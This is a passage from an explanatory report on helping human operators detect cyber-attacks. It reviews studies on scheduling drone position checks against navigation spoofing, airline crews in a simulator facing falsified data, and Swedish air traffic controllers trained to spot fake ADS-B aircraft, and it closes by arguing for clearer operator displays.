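The drone doesn't know its true position, so it can't use a plan that depends on it. The software therefore works out all the drone's moves up to the next check before working out the attacker's possible responses. The researchers call this a delayed-action game. The resulting plan doesn't depend on knowing which of the permitted attacks is under way.

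For each stage, the software looks for the plan with the best chance of avoiding hazards, reaching a suitable checkpoint and passing a check there. The plan may take a longer route over more distinctive ground. Later checks are generally less reliable, but checking too soon may force a detour. In the case study, a first check after six moves kept the detour relatively short and was about as reliable as one after seven or eight.

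The drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of success against the worst attack, but that number depends on the map and the assumptions. On a smaller map in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, three checks were enough, and the chance of success ranged from 33.7% to 94.4% depending on what the attacker did. That study based the chance of a successful check on features of the map, not on people's judgements, so its percentages mainly illustrate the method.

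The guarantee depends on the model, which omits the operator's skill and workload. The software can limit the number of checks, but it doesn't account for whether the operator will be steering another drone away from a hazard when a prompt arrives. In the model, the drone can fly on or request another check after a failed one. But a real operator who wrongly confirms a false position gives no sign that another check is needed.

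The attacks in the model are also fairly coarse. A single turn of 45 degrees can move the drone into the wrong square, whereas a drift of a few centimetres a second might leave it in the right square for a long time. The attacker also cannot act during at least the first move, because otherwise the drone might never reach its target. At the start of a flight, a company using the method would therefore have to protect the drone or confirm its position in another way.

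Computing time rises steeply with the number of moves modelled before a check. Modelling three moves took under three seconds on a desktop computer, but modelling eight involved about 2.2 million situations and took 92 minutes. That is acceptable before a planned flight but too slow for a drone that has to change its route in the air.

### Airline crews and a self-study file

A schedule prompts operators to check for an attack, but they also need to know what one looks like and how to respond. The French and Israeli civil aviation authorities, Israel's national cyber directorate and ASL Airlines France tested whether a short course would help pilots. Eight two-pilot crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 cargo flight from Lyon to Bergamo (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023, *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*).

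The pilots didn't know that the experiment concerned cyber-attacks. All the crews received a file on changes to the rudder system, which disguised the purpose. The test group also received a file on cyber threats to aircraft, which they read without an instructor shortly before the flight. Every crew then faced the same five attacks:

| False information | What could alert the crew | How crews responded |
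|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control sees the aircraft 500 feet too low | A question from the controller | Responses varied |
| A message gives the aircraft's weight without fuel as nearly five tonnes too low | The unexpected message | Responses varied |
| The fuel reading rises during the descent | No alarm or procedure | No clear recognition or adequate response |
| The GPS position drifts by about 100 metres a minute on approach | A navigation warning after about five minutes | All handled it correctly |
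| A terrain alarm sounds with the runway in sight | The alarm and a standard procedure | All handled it correctly |

The file made no clear difference. No crew realised it was facing a series of attacks, and only one crew in the test group mentioned cybersecurity. Yet no crew endangered the flight. They questioned controllers, compared instruments and considered alternatives, as they would after a fault.

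An alarm and a procedure made far more difference to the crews than reading the file. But eight crews are too few to rule out a modest benefit from training, and the researchers describe the experiment as qualitative. The seafarers briefed before their simulated passage through the Istanbul Strait did perform better than their control group, so the form of the training may matter.

The GPS result shows how crews respond to a warning, not how well they notice a slow drift unaided. The researchers made the drift slow enough that they expected crews to miss it until the warning appeared, and a controller also asked the crews to confirm that they were on the correct approach. The simulated navigation system issued the warning because its estimate of its own accuracy fell. A consistent set of counterfeit signals might not lower that estimate on a real aircraft.

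Afterwards, 12 of the 16 pilots answered a survey. Two-thirds said they were more aware of how cyber-attacks could affect safety, and over 90% said the same about the need to report them. The survey did not test whether they would recognise the next attack. The researchers concluded that simulator training might work better than a file, but warned that it could lead crews to blame attacks for ambiguous faults.

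### Swedish controllers and false aircraft

Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, gave eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers more practice with attacks that exploited ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions. Some aircraft on the simulated display ignored instructions, stood still, changed heading without permission or showed false altitudes and speeds. Others sent false identification codes or appeared twice.

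Each controller completed three 25-minute sessions. The first was for practice. They received a short briefing on the attacks before the second and watched an animated video on how to recognise them before the third. The controllers earned up to 100 points for identifying an attack quickly and lost 100 for a wrong answer or for no answer within eight minutes. The researchers then adjusted the points for the difficulty of each type of attack and divided the total by the number of attacks.

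The mean score rose from −391 in the second session to −199 in the third, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but no controller scored above zero in either session. Under the published scoring rules, missed attacks alone could not bring the average below −100. Either the controllers made several wrong reports for each attack, or the researchers calculated the scores differently from their description. The paper does not report separate hit and false-alarm rates, which would show which explanation is right.

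The video may not have caused the improvement. All participants had already spent a session looking for the same six attacks in an unfamiliar simulator, and no control group repeated the session without the video. Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that practice, the video or both could explain the result.

*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* describes an experiment better designed for this purpose, in which researchers randomly assigned drivers to either cybersecurity training or a placebo course before a simulated drive. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attacks. This is useful because operators have to look at the evidence before they can judge it, but looking more often doesn't guarantee a correct judgement.

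Attacks were also far more common in the Swedish simulation than at work. Each aircraft present at the start had a 30% chance of being part of an attack, and each new arrival had a 40% chance. One controller said it was hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. A half-day course can teach people what to look for, but the study did not test whether participants would still be looking for it months later.

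### Putting the evidence on the screen

Better displays could make operators less dependent on memory and constant vigilance. One of the Swedish controllers said that equipment at work, which the simulator lacked, can help distinguish a pilot's mistake from an attack. The French crews coped best when a warning led directly to a procedure. For a drone operator, the equivalent might be a screen that shows the camera image beside the map, marks the features to compare and gives the first action to take if they don't match.

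Operators would also have to be willing to use such a display. Elfar and colleagues warn that scheduled checks may be ineffective if operators don't trust the software that proposes them, and suggest that the software explain its choices. For example, a prompt could state that the drone is about to cross a distinctive junction and won't pass another for ten minutes. None of these studies compared displays, so nobody yet knows how many more attacks a better one would help operators catch.
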